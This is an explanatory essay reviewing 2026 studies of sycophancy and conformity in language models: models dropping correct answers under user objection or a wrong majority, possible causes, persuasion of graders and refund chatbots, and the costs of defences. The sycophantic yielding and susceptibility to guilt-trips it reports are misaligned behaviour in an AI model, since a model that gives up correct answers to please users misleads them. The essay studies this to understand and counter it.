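How a model responds to an objection seems to depend a good deal on whether it can work through the problem again. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that objections without any content made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that how often models give in rather than correct themselves depends on how much they may write before answering again. An objection may therefore help a model check its answer when it has room to do so, and otherwise only pressure it to give in.

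A model may also change its answer because its confidence was low to begin with. Suppose it gives the right answer three times the probability of the wrong one on one question, and 20 times on another. If a user's claim multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by five, the model will switch on the first question but not on the second, although the claim had the same influence on both. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, the effect of opposing opinions was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied than on those where it always gave the same answer.

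### When several models agree on a wrong answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after actors in the room had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that four other models agreed on a different answer. When the majority was wrong, models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers to general multiple-choice questions, 54.8% on difficult science questions, and 71.0% when they had to recall a fact without options to choose from. These rates can't be compared directly with Asch's because his participants could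 see the right answer in front of them.

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to abandon. But models also abandoned answers they had kept when only one other model disagreed. When four disagreed, they gave up 14.7% of those answers on general questions and 34.4% on difficult science questions.

The models' conformity looks more like a response to evidence than to social pressure. One dissenter who gave the right answer reduced conformity, as in Asch's experiments. On the general questions, the majority was slightly more persuasive when it gave a brief reason and less persuasive when it claimed to be very certain. Models with more knowledge of a subject conformed less, but larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Plausibility also mattered. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026),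 models often moved towards a word close in meaning to the one they preferred, but almost never towards a distant one.

These tests are relevant to AI agents that advise one another, since one agent's mistake can become the group's answer. They are less relevant to agents that buy or negotiate for someone. A seller gains from a buying agent's mistake and can keep adjusting its pitch, whereas the four models in this experiment had nothing to gain and never replied.

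### Why models give way

Models might yield to persuasion because they imitate human replies, because training rewards them for winning approval, or because they treat what they read as evidence. More than one of these explanations could be true. In some cases an appeal might also work through emotion vectors, but these experiments didn't test for that.

A model that imitates human writing may defer to experts and return favours because people do. If imitation is the main cause, base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, should already respond to these persuasion techniques. If training for approval is the main cause, models should become more susceptible when developers train them on people's preferences between replies.

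*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three different tests. Training on preferences increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After the previous stage, in which they learned from examples of good answers, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. But those examples can come from models that developers had trained for approval. Commercial chatbots may also have been through much heavier preference training, so the result doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy in general.

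*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers have been treating two behaviours with different origins as one. The base models in the study already deferred to claims that appeared alongside a question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version given further training dropped its answer more often.

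The two studies disagree about base models. Those that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time, more often than the finished versions did. Yang's team used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, whereas Yao and colleagues only briefly expressed doubt. Base models are also hard to test in conversation, because they may continue the text as if they were writing both parts.

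The evidence explanation fits the way base models rank sources, and a model would often be right to trust a professor. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four open models information that could correct a wrong answer. The information worked less often when presented as the user's own opinion than as a reference note, which also fits the evidence explanation. If approval-seeking were the only cause, the user's opinion should have worked more often.

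But evidence can't fully explain why models change their answers. When a user objected and named another answer, most of the trained models in Yao and colleagues' study gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. A user's disagreement alone should count for much less when a model has good grounds for its answer.

Some of Yao and colleagues' prompts could help separate these causes. In one, the user thinks the answer is B, while in another he only hopes it is, for personal reasons. His hope shows what would please him but isn't evidence about the answer, so a model that moved towards B would probably be seeking approval or imitating someone who was. In a third prompt, the user has picked B at random, which also isn't evidence and gives the model little reason to think he would be pleased if it agreed. If this prompt still moved the model towards B more than a sentence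 that merely mentioned B did, the model might be copying whatever answer someone had put forward.

To test whether training for approval makes models give in to users, researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same examples, then reward one for replies that people like and the other for accurate replies. If only the first became more likely to give in, training for approval would be the likely cause. If both gave in equally, the cause would more likely be the text or examples that both had learned from.

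### How machine targets differ from human ones

A person who wants an undeserved refund can usually try a guilt trip on the same shop assistant only once or twice before the assistant becomes suspicious. With a chatbot that has no memory of earlier sessions, he can start again as often as he likes. If his message works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, he has an 87% chance of getting at least one refund in 100 attempts.

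Forgetting also protects the chatbot. Nobody can wear it down over several months, as they might a colleague, if every session starts afresh.

Identical copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses. In a shop with 50 human assistants, a story that moves one of them may annoy another. But when a company uses one model for all its customers, a customer who finds a message that works can post it online for everyone else to use. The message may not work every time, because a model's responses are partly random.

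Copies of a model are also bad at checking one another. Suppose three independent advisers say that a supplier is reliable, and each opinion doubles the odds that this is true. Together they multiply the odds by eight. But if the advisers are copies of one model that have all read the same misleading brochure, their agreement may be little more evidence than a single opinion, so the odds should only about double. An agent that treats the three opinions as independent will be far too confident in the supplier.

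Developers can test and retrain a model in ways that nobody could use on a person. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 versions of their exchanges, often changing just one line. When developers find a weakness this way, they can correct it in every copy of the model at once, but the correction may make the model worse at accepting good advice.

### What defences cost

Hwang and colleagues tried the simplest defence, which is to tell the model to ignore persuasion, on one of their maths graders. The instruction partly reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning step by step tended to strengthen the effect of persuasion, because the grader often made the persuasive sentence part of its explanation.

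Instructions can also make a model more likely to reject valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions that demanded an immediate answer. They measured how often each model kept a correct answer when the other models were wrong, and how often it accepted a correction when they were right. When models improved on one measure, they got worse on the other. With an instruction called Reflection, the strongest of the methods from earlier research, models kept 7.9 points more of their correct answers on the general questions but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections.

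Reflection makes a group's answers more accurate only if correct models face a mistaken majority at least about twice as often as mistaken models face a correct one (15.3 ÷ 7.9 ≈ 1.9). Among competent advisers, the majority is usually right, so reflection would probably do more harm than good.

Reasoning worked better in this experiment than it had for the maths grader. On subjects where models could work out the answer, asking them to reason first raised the share of correct answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. On questions of pure recall, it brought the usual trade-off between the two. The maths grader may have done badly because it was reasoning about text that already contained the persuasion. If so, it would be sensible to have the grader solve the problem before it sees the student's solution.

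Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's own earlier answer with either a complete calculation or only its result. The model was much better at holding on to a correct result when it had the complete calculation. But when the calculation contained an error, the model was also more likely to defend the wrong result against some objections.

Retraining has similar drawbacks. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep correct answers when a user objected. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good evidence. The same model improved on both measures, however, when the questions were about people and other specific subjects. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced this trade-off but didn't remove it. Qwen3 8B had rarely given in before,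 but training it to resist made it give in more often on all four sets of questions.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components were involved when a model gave in to pressure and when it accepted evidence. This may explain why it is hard to suppress one without the other.

For some decisions, a company can avoid relying on the model's judgement. If a refund depends on a bereavement, the chatbot can ask for a death certificate, and a separate program can check it and issue the payment. Guilt-tripping the chatbot is then not enough to get a refund, but honest customers have to find the certificate while grieving.
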